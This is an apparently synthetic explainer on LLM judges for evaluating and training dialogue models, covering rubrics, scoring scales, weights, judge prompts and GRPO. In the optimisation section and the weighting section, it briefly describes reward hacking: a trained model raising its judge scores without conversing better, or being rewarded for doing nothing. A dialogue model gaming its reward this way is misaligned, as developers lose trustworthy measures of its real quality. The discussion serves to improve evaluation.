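# LLM judges for diagnosing and improving dialogue models

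## What an LLM judge of dialogue does and what it replaces

A dialogue model converses with a user over several turns, in text or speech. A turn is what one speaker says or writes before the other takes over. An LLM judge is a large language model that assesses another model's output against stated criteria. For dialogue, the judge takes a transcript or recording and returns a verdict in a fixed format. Developers use these verdicts to find problems in a dialogue model and, increasingly, to train a better one.

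Suppose a customer tells a furniture shop's assistant that the lamp from order 4471 has arrived with a cracked shade. The assistant apologises and asks for a photograph, which she sends. The assistant thanks her, confirms that the shop replaces damaged goods free of charge, and asks for her order number.

A human annotator given a list of failure categories, each a named and defined kind of error, would tick "asks for information the user already gave", note that it happened in the assistant's second turn, and perhaps add that the information was in the customer's first message. If also asked for an overall mark, the annotator might give three out of five where a colleague gives four. An LLM judge given the same transcript and list would return nearly the same record: the category, the word "present", the turn, the two passages that show the error, and a sentence of reasoning. A developer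 can afford to have the judge check every conversation the assistant held last week, but can afford human annotation for only a sample.

### Why conversations are hard to score

An assistant's request for an order number is a fault if the customer has already given the number. The request alone doesn't reveal this. In *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents*, Luo and Gao (2026) describe work at Meta on assistants that answer customers for businesses. They argue that the most damaging faults are of this kind, visible only across several turns: the assistant asks again for information it already has, contradicts an earlier commitment, or carries on while the customer repeats an unanswered question.

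Skill at single replies also predicts little about longer exchanges. *ToolTurns* (2026), a benchmark for agents that call software tools during a conversation, reports that every agent succeeded less often on each of the two follow-up requests than on the initial one. *RankJudge* (2026), which generates test conversations for judges, likewise interprets earlier benchmarks as showing that single-turn ability does not carry over to longer conversations and that unreliability compounds over successive turns.

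A message can also have many acceptable replies. Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016), in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, give the example of a friend who suggests going to see a film. The recorded human reply declines in favour of something active, while a model's reply accepts and mentions a new film about Turing. Both make sense, though they have almost nothing in common. Factual correctness can vary with the setting too. As Luo and Gao point out, a promise to ship within three days can be true for one merchant and fabricated for another. The judge therefore needs the merchant's own documents.

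The user also reacts to what the model says, so developers can't reliably test a new version by replaying old customers' messages to it. A stored "yes" or "that one" stops making sense once the new version asks a different question. Developers therefore often use a user simulator, a language model that plays the customer, and they then have to check the simulator too.

### What people used before

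The simplest method is to ask users. Few answer, and Luo and Gao cite production evidence that most explicit feedback can come from a small subset of users. Asking also interrupts the conversation. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, instead searched two large chat logs for implicit feedback, such as a user's complaint that an answer needed clarifying. Training on the content of this feedback helped on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

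For task-oriented systems there was a more ambitious answer. In 1997 Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE*, proposed to predict user satisfaction from quantities that a developer can measure. They treated a task as a table of values that the two sides must exchange; for a train enquiry these are the departure city, the arrival city, the part of the day and the departure time. Task success is then the match between the values actually exchanged and the correct ones, with a correction for chance:

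κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

Here P(A) is the proportion of values that match and P(E) the proportion that would match by luck. Against success the framework sets costs c_i, such as the number of utterances or the number of utterances spent on repairing misunderstandings. Each quantity enters as a Z score, N, meaning its distance from the average in standard deviations, so that seconds and utterances become comparable:

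Performance = α · N(κ) − Σ w_i · N(c_i)

The weights α and w_i come from a linear regression on users' answers to a satisfaction survey. Once developers have the weights, they can stop surveying users.

Walker and colleagues illustrated the method with invented data for sixteen users and two train-timetable systems. The regression gave success a weight of 0.40 and repair utterances a weight of 0.78. The system that confirmed every detail explicitly got more of the values right, but it scored lower than the quicker one, −0.44 against 0.44, because its users spent so long on repairs. With so few users, the difference was only a trend. A merit of the method is that designers can settle this kind of trade-off by measurement instead of argument.

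Walker and colleagues warned against applying a PARADISE function fitted on one system or task to another. The *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) describes tests on three working systems, in which the regression predicted satisfaction much better for a train-schedule service than for a voice-dialling one and could not distinguish between groups of users. Walker and colleagues also conceded that their success measure gives the same score whether the system finds a fast train or a slow one. The measure relies on a table of values, which an open-ended conversation does not have. By the time of *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021), a review, researchers mostly cited PARADISE as a baseline because newer chatbots had become too complex for it.

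Researchers borrowed word-overlap metrics from translation and summarisation to evaluate open-ended chat. These metrics compare a model's reply with a reference reply that a person wrote. BLEU counts how many of the reply's short word sequences, usually up to four words long, also occur in the reference, and penalises replies that are too short. METEOR also counts synonyms and paraphrases as matches. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that both replies contain in the same order, gaps allowed. In the example of the two friends, the cheerful reply about Turing gets a BLEU score of 0.

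A 2016 experiment by Liu and colleagues showed how badly this works. They asked 25 volunteers to rate 100 replies from Twitter conversations and 100 from technical-support chats about Ubuntu, an operating system, on a scale of one to five, and kept the ratings of 23. The rank correlation between four-word BLEU and the human ratings was 0.34 on Twitter and 0.12 on Ubuntu, where no metric had a significant correlation. The ratings of two random halves of the volunteers correlated at about 0.95. The sample was small, with twenty conversations per source and one reference reply for each. But Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) also found the classical metrics unreliable in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, using over 30,000 sets of human labels on dialogues by professional script writers. They found that single LLM judges without a reference reply were unreliable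 too, and that a learned combination of several judges correlated about 30% better with human judgments.

### How consistent human evaluation is

Human ratings remained the standard throughout, but there are several ways to collect them. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, compared five methods with crowdworkers. In four of them, workers judged either each reply as it came or the whole dialogue at the end, and saw either one model or two side by side. In the fifth, they compared dialogues that each model had held with itself. The study tested the methods on BlenderBot, a chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters, and three closely related models. The table gives the share of comparisons that BlenderBot won when the question was which model the worker would prefer for a long conversation.

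| BlenderBot against | Two models, each turn | Two models, whole dialogue | Two models, self-chat | One model, each turn | One model, whole dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itself without a minimum reply length | 74% | 77% | 82% | 55% | 58% |
| A version with 90 million parameters | 49% | 56% | 55% | 59% | 60% |
| A same-size model without dialogue training | 93% | 70% | 66% | 64% | 71% |

The model without dialogue training loses 93% of the time under one method and 64% under another. Smith and colleagues suggest that a worker in the middle of a chat notices a nonsensical reply immediately, while someone reading a finished transcript may miss it. Differences in length, however, stand out when two dialogues are shown side by side. They found no method that was best for all three pairs.

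A high percentage counts as "sensitivity" here only because the researchers expected BlenderBot to be the better model. Workers who just like long replies would also produce the first row of the table. Three pairs of similar, now rather old models are also a weak basis for general advice, as Smith and colleagues admit.

Consistency was a more worrying problem. Scores for single models varied so much with the day they were collected that the researchers had to run all four models at the same time. Marks out of five for a whole dialogue varied most between batches of ratings. These marks also reflected the later turns more than the earlier ones, possibly because workers remembered the later turns better. Comparing one pair of models on one question took about six worker-hours.

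More recent projects report similar time and expense for human ratings. For *F-Actor* (2026), a study of spoken dialogue, twelve researchers each rated sixty dialogue samples, in sessions that averaged 56 minutes. Together they spent about eleven hours rating 240 samples three times each. Specialists cost far more; *Metric Match* (2026) cites rates of up to $500 an hour for oncologists.

Paying people to rate dialogues does not guarantee that they will agree. In *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* (2026), which concerns practice consultations for medical students, two annotators rated each of twelve dialogues. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and values near zero mean none, they reached 0.13 for naturalness, −0.13 for fluency and −0.04 for coherence. Twelve dialogues are too few to prove much, but if people disagree this much about fluency, it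 is unclear whose ratings an LLM judge should match. The same project's LLM judge came closer to people when it scored consultations against a clinical checklist.

Public datasets have this problem as well. *Neural Models and Language Model Prompting* (Elizabeth, Kasicka and colleagues, 2025) describes an entry to a contest in automatic dialogue evaluation. The official training data had 185 dialogues with one annotator each, and relevance was scored from 0 to 100 in the training data but from 1 to 10 in the test data. The team's prompted judges correlated only modestly with the human scores, and such labels make it hard to tell how much of the shortfall came from the judges. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) argues more generally that researchers still do not agree on what human judgement is or how to collect it.

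An LLM judge should not be expected to match human labels perfectly, because human annotators also disagree with each other. On well-defined questions, some judges agree with human labels at least as often as the annotators agree with each other. In *MSI-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of voice assistants in conversations with several speakers, the judge matched human pass-or-fail labels 82.6% of the time, while the human annotators matched each other 79.3% of the time.

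### Diagnosis and optimisation

Diagnosis means establishing what went wrong, where in the conversation, and how often across many conversations. For the furniture shop, a useful diagnosis might be that the assistant asks again for the order number in one in twenty-five conversations, nearly always just after the customer has sent a picture, so an engineer would know where to look. Luo and Gao's system also separates the model's failures from cases in which the business never supplied the necessary fact, because retraining the model can't supply a missing price list. Each of their judges returns a yes or no with its reasoning in free text, so a person can check the answer.

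Optimisation turns the verdicts into a training signal, which usually has to be a single number. The location of a problem and the reason for it are lost unless the designers find a way to keep them. One judge can serve both diagnosis and optimisation. The *Dual-Axis Generative Reward Model Toward Semantic and Turn-taking Robustness* (2026), built for full-duplex dialogue (speech in which the model listens and talks at the same time), produces both a structured assessment and an overall score.

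A judge needs to be much more reliable when it is used to train a model than when it is used for diagnosis. A developer reading a diagnosis can ignore an absurd verdict, but training uses every score, and the model may learn to raise its scores without conversing any better, a problem known as reward hacking. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) shows examples from models trained with an LLM judge. The strongest judge tested in that paper had correlations of only about 0.35 with human ratings of intention and style.

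### The reinforcement learning behind optimisation

In reinforcement learning, a model called the policy learns from scores on its own attempts. Training adjusts the policy to increase these scores, called rewards, and any model that produces them is a reward model. An LLM judge that writes out its reasoning before the score is a generative reward model.

Developers can use a judge's verdicts to train a dialogue model offline or online. In offline training, the model learns from a fixed set of conversations that the judge has already scored, so developers can inspect the verdicts and discard bad ones before training starts. In online reinforcement learning, the model generates a batch of conversations, the judge scores them, and the model is updated on those scores before it generates the next batch. As the model changes, the judge may soon be scoring conversations unlike any on which people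 checked it.

A common online method is Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems. For each prompt the policy writes a group of outputs, and output i receives the reward r_i. Its advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

where the mean and the standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. In words, the advantage is how far an output's reward lies above or below its group's average, measured in standard deviations. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. An older method, PPO, needs a second model to estimate what reward to expect; GRPO uses the group's average for that. Because an output's value depends entirely on its peers, GRPO often uses many more samples per prompt, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes.

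Suppose the customer has just sent her photograph. The policy writes four replies, and the judge scores them 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.1, with the lowest score for the reply that asks for the order number. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of 1, 0.33, 0.33 and −1.67. A judge that scored all four replies too high by the same amount would do no harm, because subtracting the mean removes the error. If all four replies received the same score, the policy would learn nothing from them.

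A drawback of the division is that a slight and possibly accidental preference by the judge can change the policy as much as a clear failure does. If the judge had given 0.53, 0.51, 0.51 and 0.45, the advantages would have been exactly the same.

*Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) describes the full update, in which every token (word or piece of a word) in an output receives that output's advantage, and a clipping rule limits each change. If the output is a whole conversation with one reward, the assistant's apology and its sensible request for a photograph receive the same negative advantage as the question about the order number. In the paper, the reward comes from a rule-based checker that compares a mathematical answer with the correct one. No such checker exists for most of what matters in a conversation, so developers use an LLM judge.

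## Deciding which failures to look for and how to score them

A developer who wants an LLM judge first has to choose how much of a conversation to judge at once, which failure categories to use, which criteria to put under each category, what scale to mark them on and how much to weight each one. A criterion is one checkable statement about what the dialogue model should or should not have done, and a rubric is the whole set of criteria with any weights. Even a judge that follows its rubric perfectly will miss a failure that the rubric leaves out.

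### How much to judge at once

The smallest useful unit to score is the turn. *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2022) introduces ABC-Eval, a method in which human annotators mark whether each chatbot turn shows a particular behaviour, such as contradicting something the chatbot said earlier. The conversation's score for that behaviour is the share of chatbot turns marked. Developers can then see where a fault occurred and how common it is.

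Some failures can't be found in any single turn. The furniture shop's assistant could give seven sensible replies and never arrange the replacement lamp. To catch this, the judge must assess the whole conversation, or at least the part that deals with one request. *ToolTurns* reports scores for both. Each of its conversations contains three requests, and the judge decides separately whether the assistant fully satisfied each one. The best of nine assistants, Claude Opus 4.8, satisfied 69.6% of requests but satisfied all three in only 39.8% of conversations. (If success on one request had no bearing on the next, the second figure would be about 0.696³, or 34%, so failures cluster somewhat.) The two measures rank the nine assistants almost identically (rank correlation 0.97), so the choice of unit affects an assistant's score much more than its rank.

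Cutting a conversation into pieces can mislead the judge. In one *ToolTurns* conversation, a tool returned a balance of 2.5 ether and 3,000 units of a digital dollar for the user's cryptocurrency wallet. The user then asked for a breakdown, a different tool returned an empty list, and the assistant repeated the earlier figures. The judge was given only the tool results for the current request, so it labeled the figures fabricated. The assistant may still have been wrong to ignore the conflict between the tools, but a developer who believed the judge's explanation would look for a hallucination that never happened. The missing context also weakens the finding that every assistant did worse on follow-up requests, because *ToolTurns* does not establish how much of the drop comes from the judge not seeing earlier evidence.

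Other faults show up only across several conversations. If an assistant promises a new lampshade on Monday and shows no memory of the promise on Thursday, each conversation may still be acceptable on its own. ABC-Eval and *ToolTurns* both treat every conversation as self-contained, so a developer whose product remembers its users would need extra criteria to catch these faults.

### Finding the categories

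One way to find failure categories is to read a sample of real transcripts, write a short note on everything that went wrong, group similar notes, and give each group a name and a definition. Two people then apply the definitions separately to fresh transcripts. Where they disagree, the definition usually needs revising. For example, when a furniture shop's assistant reads an order number back for confirmation, one annotator might mark "asks for information the user already gave" and another might not. The definition then needs a sentence on whether confirmations count.

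Published lists of chatbot behaviours can save some of the reading. Finch and colleagues began with a literature review and drew most heavily on categories that Higashinaka and colleagues had based on analyses of chatbot errors. They ended up with 16 behaviours. Most are faults, such as ignoring what the user just said or getting a fact wrong, but some are neutral or welcome, such as following up on the user's idea.

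The researchers revised the definitions over four pilot rounds, using new conversations each time. In the first round, annotators had to track between four and nine labels at once and complained that there was too much to remember. Their agreement was only 0.18 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as κ does. After the researchers split the work into smaller tasks of one to four related labels, agreement rose to 0.49. Some of this increase came from having more graduate students in the second round. Among graduate students alone, agreement rose from 0.39 to 0.50, on a handful of dialogues. The researchers then wrote examples that should and should not receive each label, concentrating on turns that several annotators had got wrong, and built training conversations around them.

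Categories can overlap, in which case the rubric counts one fault twice. Finch and colleagues tested for this with a regression that used the rates of all the behaviours to predict the overall quality ratings given by the students who had talked to the chatbots. They removed behaviours one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal harmed the prediction least. If removing a behaviour makes no difference, the remaining ones already provide the same information. Most of the behaviours strongly linked to quality, including self-contradiction, repetition, irrelevance and lack of empathy, added information that the others didn't. Ratings of whole dialogues for eight qualities, such as consistency and informativeness, overlapped much more, perhaps because annotators who liked a conversation tended to rate everything about it highly.

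This test only shows whether a category helps predict how much people liked a conversation. Antisocial replies were so rare in the study that their rate did not distinguish any two of the chatbots. A developer who relied only on the statistics might mistakenly drop the category. Two categories may also predict the same low ratings but need quite different fixes.

Designers can also write definitions that prevent overlap. The *ToolTurns* instructions for each aspect of quality list what the judge should leave to the other aspects. For example, if an assistant misreads a tool's result and then sticks to its misreading, the judge should deduct marks for correctness, not consistency. There is no standard number of categories. *RankJudge* has seven flaw categories for text, and spoken dialogue needs more to cover timing errors.

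### Whether marking behaviours is more reliable

For the main study, Finch and colleagues collected 400 conversations, each about thirty messages long, between students and four chatbots. Hired annotators assessed them by four methods: marking behaviours, rating each turn from one to five, rating each whole dialogue from one to five, and choosing the better of two dialogues. A second annotator repeated the work for 100 of the conversations. Annotators agreed more on most of the behaviours than on most of the ratings and comparisons.

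The researchers also counted how many of the six possible pairs of chatbots each measure could tell apart at the 5% significance level.

| Quality | Marking behaviours | Rating each turn | Rating the dialogue | Comparing two dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Self-contradiction 5, repetition 3, contradicting the user 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Knowledge | Correct facts 5, wrong facts 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
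| Emotional understanding | Empathy 3, lack of empathy 5 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Relevance | Ignoring the user 2, irrelevance 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

Marking behaviours does better on every row except relevance, where rating each turn does slightly better. Marking the final set of labels takes a median of 15.2 minutes per dialogue, compared with 19.9 minutes for rating each turn and 2.8 for rating the dialogue as a whole. Finch and colleagues still consider the whole-dialogue rating perhaps the cheapest sound way to measure overall quality, but they recommend marking behaviours, their own method, for finding particular strengths and weaknesses.

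It is less clear that the yes-or-no format caused the better agreement. Before annotators could mark behaviours, they had to complete three training conversations with feedback and pass a test on the last. The study describes no such training for the ratings, so training may explain part of the difference. The researchers had also hoped to use students and ordinary crowdworkers, but too few students took part and too many crowdworkers failed the training. The results cover only four chatbots, all from 2020 or 2021.

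The study does show why it helps developers to score behaviours separately. Violations of common sense appeared in about 15–20% of the chatbots' replies and were among the best predictors of a poor conversation, whereas displays of knowledge predicted quality poorly. A developer with only a single overall rating would not have known to work on common sense first.

### General criteria and criteria for each case

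A general rubric applies the same criteria to every conversation. The one in *ToolTurns* covers five aspects of how an assistant uses its tools, and the judge assesses each aspect in a separate call. The last column gives the lowest and highest average marks among the nine assistants.

| Aspect | Weight | What the judge checks | Range of averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.30 | The assistant reports and interprets tool results accurately | 0.708–0.866 |
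| Consistency | 0.20 | It does not contradict facts it took from tools earlier | 0.836–0.924 |
| Relevance | 0.20 | Its tool calls suit the user's request | 0.581–0.788 |
| Efficiency | 0.20 | It makes no redundant calls | 0.433–0.696 |
| Adaptability | 0.10 | It copes with tool failures and unclear requests | 0.569–0.908 |

A general rubric works on conversations that nobody anticipated, so the furniture shop could apply one to everything its assistant said last week. But the judge has to work out what the assistant should have done in each one, and rules that sound sensible can produce odd results. The *ToolTurns* instructions give full marks for efficiency to an assistant that calls no tools, even if it should have called some. If such an assistant asks a sensible clarifying question and then answers from memory without claiming to have looked anything up, it could receive 0 for relevance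 and 1 for the other four aspects, or 0.8 overall.

That is close to GPT-5.4-mini's average of 0.817, the highest rubric score of the nine assistants. GPT-5.4-mini called no tools on 28.3% of initial requests, far more often than any other assistant, and was second worst at satisfying requests. Across all nine assistants, the rank correlation between rubric score and success was only 0.23.

In one conversation, the user asked about the Samsung Galaxy S23, but the tool's list of phone brands was cut off after Lenovo. GPT-5.4-mini explained the problem, gave up on all three of the user's requests, and scored 0.925 on the rubric. Claude Opus 4.8 warned the user that the database was unreliable and described the phone from its own knowledge. The judge decided that this satisfied all three requests, but it scored only 0.60 on the rubric. Which behaviour is better depends on the product, since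 a shop that must never quote unverified specifications might prefer an assistant that gives up. The designers of a general rubric make that choice in advance for every conversation, perhaps without noticing.

Criteria written for each case leave less for the judge to decide. *MedDialogRubrics* (Gong, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tests models that play a doctor interviewing a patient, who is played by another model. It has more than 60,000 criteria for 5,200 invented patients, or about twelve per patient. For a patient with headaches, one criterion might be that the doctor asks whether bright light makes the headaches worse. The judge only has to check whether the doctor asked and mark the criterion as satisfied or not satisfied.

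A language model drafts the criteria from the patient's case and clinical evidence. A second model scores each draft for qualities such as relevance and coverage, and a third checks hard requirements, such as whether the questions cover the warning signs in the guidelines. Drafts that fail go back for revision. Three experts then vote on each criterion, which is kept if at least two of them approve it. Overlapping criteria are then merged and reworded in line with the experts' comments. The experts therefore select and correct criteria more than they write them, and no step is specifically for adding a question that the model forgot.

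Results from case-specific criteria are easy to act on. The strongest doctor model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, covered only about 52% of the criteria, and a developer can see which questions it missed. But someone has to know in advance who the patient is and what a good doctor would ask. Such criteria therefore suit a fixed test set much better than live conversations, where a model would have to write new criteria and people would have to check them. They suit open-ended chat even less, because a reply to a friend who suggests seeing a film doesn't have to include specific points. A developer can reasonably use general criteria to monitor live conversations and case-specific ones to test each new version of the model.

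### Yes-or-no marks and graded scales

The main argument for yes-or-no marks is that people and judges agree on them more easily. In *ToolTurns*, the judge and human annotators reached a chance-corrected agreement (κ) of 0.68 on whether the assistant had satisfied a request. They reached only 0.53 on the five-level marks for efficiency, even though the version of κ used there penalises near misses lightly. The scale may not explain the whole difference, because whether a request succeeded is also a simpler question than how efficiently the assistant handled it. Counting yes-or-no marks also gives the failure rates that a diagnosis needs.

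A strict yes-or-no mark doesn't show how serious a failure is. When asked about an upcoming Lakers basketball game, Claude Opus 4.8 found a date and said it could not confirm the starting time. GPT-OSS-120B, given the same opening question, invented a schedule and attributed it to the league's website. The judge failed both answers because neither fully met the request.

A graded scale can separate them, provided that each level has a description, known as an anchor point. For correctness, the *ToolTurns* anchors run as follows:

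- 1: the assistant used all tool results correctly.
- 0.75: it made minor errors with little impact.
- 0.5: noticeable errors affected parts of the answer.
- 0.25: major errors made the answer unreliable.
- 0: it misused tool results severely or repeatedly.

A judge that is unsure between two levels must choose the lower. The level descriptions help, but the judge still has to decide when a minor error becomes a noticeable one. The 0.75 anchor for efficiency is better because it mentions one or two slightly redundant steps, which a person can count. Small differences between averages also mean little on this scale, since moving 4% of conversations by one level can change the average by 0.01.

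It is often best to split a graded question into several yes-or-no questions. For the basketball game, these could be whether the assistant gave a date that a tool result supports, whether it gave the starting time, and whether it avoided inventing anything. Claude Opus 4.8 would meet two of these criteria and GPT-OSS-120B none. The developer gets a graded score and can also see which criteria were met. This works less well for qualities like warmth or naturalness, which are hard to break into checkable parts. For those, a scale with good anchors is probably better.

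### Weights and what they can hide

To combine yes-or-no criteria into one score, a developer gives each criterion i a weight w_i and computes

S = Σ w_i m_i / Σ w_i

where m_i is 1 if the conversation meets criterion i and 0 if it does not. Gong and colleagues score their consultations this way. With weights of 5, 3 and 2 and the second criterion unmet, S = (5 + 0 + 2) / 10 = 0.7.

Suppose two patients have headaches, and each case has three criteria with these weights. One doctor model doesn't ask the question with weight 3, which is whether migraines run in the family. The other also misses its question with weight 3, but that question is whether the pain came on suddenly, which can be a sign of bleeding in the brain. Both models score 0.7, so the two consultations look equally good to anyone who sees only the scores.

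Giving the safety question a larger weight does little to fix this. If the doctor meets the other two criteria, worth 7 together, and misses a safety criterion of weight w, the score is 7 / (7 + w). Lowering the score to 0.1 takes a weight of 63, and the other criteria then hardly count in any conversation. It is better to keep such a criterion out of the average and report it separately, or to fail the whole conversation whenever the model misses it. *PersonalPlan* (Wen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar rule when training a model to write tutoring plans. A plan that could not run receives a fixed penalty outside the weighted sum, so high marks elsewhere do not make up for it.

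A criterion's weight can also mislead readers about how much it affects a ranking. A criterion on which all models score alike cannot separate them, however heavy its weight. In *ToolTurns*, correctness has a weight of 0.30 and efficiency only 0.20, but the assistants differ much more in efficiency. Multiplying each weight by the range of the assistants' average scores on that criterion gives about 0.053 for efficiency and 0.047 for correctness, so efficiency has more influence on the overall scores.

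Negative weights penalise things the model should not do. For these criteria, m_i is 1 when the model does the harmful thing. Gong and colleagues write that they add up the positive and negative weights and divide by the sum of the positive ones, which is the highest score a doctor can reach. Their formula, however, divides by the sum of all the weights. The two versions agree only when every weight is positive, as they probably are for questions that a doctor must ask.

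Suppose the rubric with weights 5, 3 and 2 gains a fourth criterion, with weight −4, for telling the patient to double a dose without asking what else she takes. A doctor who earns 7 points and then gives this advice scores (7 − 4) / 10 = 0.3 by the text and 3 / 6 = 0.5 by the formula. A doctor who does everything right scores 1 by the text and 10 / 6 ≈ 1.67 by the formula. Anyone who uses the method with negative weights should follow the text, because a score above the maximum makes no sense.

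Rewording the criterion as "does not advise doubling the dose", with a weight of +4, would avoid negative numbers, but a doctor model that asks no questions and gives no advice would then score 4 / 14, or 0.29. If the score later becomes a training reward, the model would be rewarded for doing nothing.

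## Building the judge

Most LLM judges are ordinary language models with a carefully written prompt. *Audio MultiChallenge* (Gosai, Vuong and colleagues, 2025) includes the prompt used to grade voice assistants, so we can follow one judging call closely.

### One call from start to finish

The *Audio MultiChallenge* test has 452 recorded conversations and 1,712 yes-or-no criteria that people wrote for them. In one conversation, a user is planning a hiking trip and the assistant has set a target of 3,000 to 3,500 calories a day. The user drops breakfast, then asks the assistant to replace the trail mix, energy bars and jerky on the food list with fruit, white bread and cheese. The criterion is that the new list still adds up to 3,000 to 3,500 calories.

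The judge's prompt opens with the task of deciding how well the assistant's last turn follows one criterion. It then gives the conversation, the criterion, the format instructions and a worked example in which a pizza recipe with cheese fails a criterion about avoiding dairy. The judge must reply with only two labelled fields, an explanation followed by true or false. For example, one assistant, Qwen 3 Omni, claimed that its new list reached the calorie target, but the items came to only about 1,700 calories. A correct reply from the judge would explain the shortfall and end with "false".

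The judge's reply has no field for the turn at fault because the judge assesses only the last turn. Gosai and colleagues give every assistant the same earlier turns, so all of them answer the same final message. The furniture shop's developer has to check whole conversations and needs a third field with the numbers of the relevant turns and a short quotation from each. A simple program can then confirm that the quoted words occur in the transcript, which catches invented quotations.

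The judge also needs the facts, which *Audio MultiChallenge* includes in its criteria. In one example, a user mentions buying a "cool thing" while something buzzes in the background, and later asks how to use it. The criterion is that the answer should identify a vibrating device such as an electric toothbrush or razor, so the judge can mark the text of the answer without hearing the buzz. Nobody writes such criteria for live conversations, so the furniture shop's developer would have to put the returns policy, the order record and the results of all the assistant's tool calls into the judge's prompt. As the cryptocurrency example from *ToolTurns* showed, a judge that sees only some of the tool results can mistake a true figure for an invented one.

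Allowing "cannot assess" as a third verdict helps, since otherwise the judge has to guess when evidence is missing. The developer should also count the judge's replies that the software can't read, separately from the dialogue model's failures. Unreadable replies were once a serious problem. *JudgeLM* (Zhu, Wang and Wang, 2023) found that Vicuna-13B, an open model of the time, failed to give the required pair of scores for 77% of questions before it was trained for the task.

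With the *Audio MultiChallenge* prompt, six judge models had chance-corrected agreement (κ) with human graders of 0.77 to 0.87, and o4 Mini scored highest. This agreement is high, but the contributors had written each criterion to be easy to check.

### One criterion per call or the whole rubric

A judge can assess one criterion per call, as in *Audio MultiChallenge*, or all criteria at once. The argument for separate calls draws on research showing that human raters' general impression of a person affects their marks for unrelated qualities. Similarly, a judge that has just marked the furniture shop's assistant as rude may be biased towards marking it as inaccurate. Separate calls also let the developer reword one criterion without affecting the verdicts on the others.

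*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares LLM judges with "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. Its main conclusions were the same whether the LLM judges were given one criterion at a time or the whole rubric. The paper tested three inexpensive LLM judges (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) and two decision models (TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider) on 5,003 pairs of a text and a criterion, drawn from seven benchmarks with human labels. Some of the texts were dialogues.

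The choice therefore seems to matter less than one would expect from the argument based on human raters. Separate calls are still the safer default when a judge could easily confuse the rubric's criteria, and the extra cost is smaller than it looks, as the arithmetic below shows.

### Whether the explanation comes first

A language model writes from left to right, so an explanation can influence the verdict only if it comes first. In the hiking example, a judge that must start with "true" or "false" gives its verdict before it has added up any calories in writing. But some models reason privately before they write anything, so the order of the fields should matter less for them.

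The measured benefit of explaining before scoring is modest. Zhu and colleagues trained two versions of a small judge to compare pairs of answers, one that wrote its scores first and one that wrote its explanation first. They agreed with GPT-4's verdicts almost equally often, 75.9% of the time for the scores-first version and 75.5% for the other. The explanation-first version was less biased towards one position. The gap between its errors in favour of the first answer and those in favour of the second was 4.5 percentage points, compared with 13.1 for the scores-first version. Zhu and colleagues still chose to put the scores first, because the judge can then skip the explanation. On a single graphics processor, this cut the time for 5,000 pairs from 6 hours 40 minutes to 24 minutes.

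The decision models give further reason to doubt that explanations make verdicts much more accurate. Jev gives no explanations. In 27 comparisons with the LLM judges, it was significantly less accurate in four and significantly more accurate in four. Many of the other comparisons were inconclusive, so there may still be small differences in accuracy. The better reason to ask for an explanation is that a person needs it to check the verdict and repair the dialogue model. A developer can reasonably leave it out if nobody will read it.

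### Judging one conversation or comparing two

Pointwise judging scores one conversation by itself, while pairwise judging picks the better of two. *Learning an Efficient Multi-Turn Dialogue Evaluator from Multiple Judges* (Tang, Feng et al., 2025) used pairwise labels because earlier studies had found that language models compare more reliably than they score. A judge making comparisons doesn't have to apply a score like "four out of five" consistently.

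How often a judge agrees with people, however, depends heavily on whether ties are counted. Tang and colleagues tested GPT-4o on pairs from MT-Bench, a set of conversations with human preferences. GPT-4o chose the same winner as people in 90.6% of pairs when they left out ties, but matched the human label in only 77.3% when they included them. A judge that is good at picking clear winners may be much worse at recognising ties.

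Comparing assistants also takes more judge calls than scoring them individually. Scoring nine assistants on one conversation takes nine calls, but comparing every pair takes 36, or 72 if the judge sees each pair in both orders to cancel any position bias. If each assistant talks to its own user or user simulator, the conversations soon diverge, and the judge may prefer the assistant that had the easier user.

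Pointwise judging is better for diagnosis. If both versions of the furniture shop's assistant ask again for the order number, a pairwise comparison can only produce a winner or a tie, so the developer learns nothing about the fault they share. Pairwise judging is useful for deciding which version to release and for collecting preferences to train another model.

### Taking the top answer or the expected score

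Before a language model writes a score, it computes a probability for each possible next token. A developer can take the likeliest score, or use all the probabilities to compute an expected score:

E = Σ s · p(s)

Here s runs over the possible scores and p(s) is the probability of each. Suppose the judge rates helpfulness from 1 to 5. For one conversation it gives a probability of 0.5 to a score of 3, 0.4 to a 4 and 0.1 to a 5. For another it gives 0.5 to a 3, 0.4 to a 2 and 0.1 to a 1. The most likely score is 3 both times, but the expected scores are 3.6 and 2.4. Expected scores also produce fewer ties, which helps in GRPO because tied rewards give the policy no training signal.

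It is less clear whether expected scores are closer to human ones. Rao and Callison-Burch compared expected scores with top answers on seven sets of texts with graded labels. For Jev, the expected score was significantly more accurate on four sets and significantly less accurate on none. On single turns of dialogue from one benchmark, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 66.7%. For the Decider, the expected score was significantly better on two sets and worse on two. The wording of the questions also differed between the methods, and only the top-answer method could decline to judge. They also rounded each expected score to the nearest level, which removes the fine gradations that are its main attraction.

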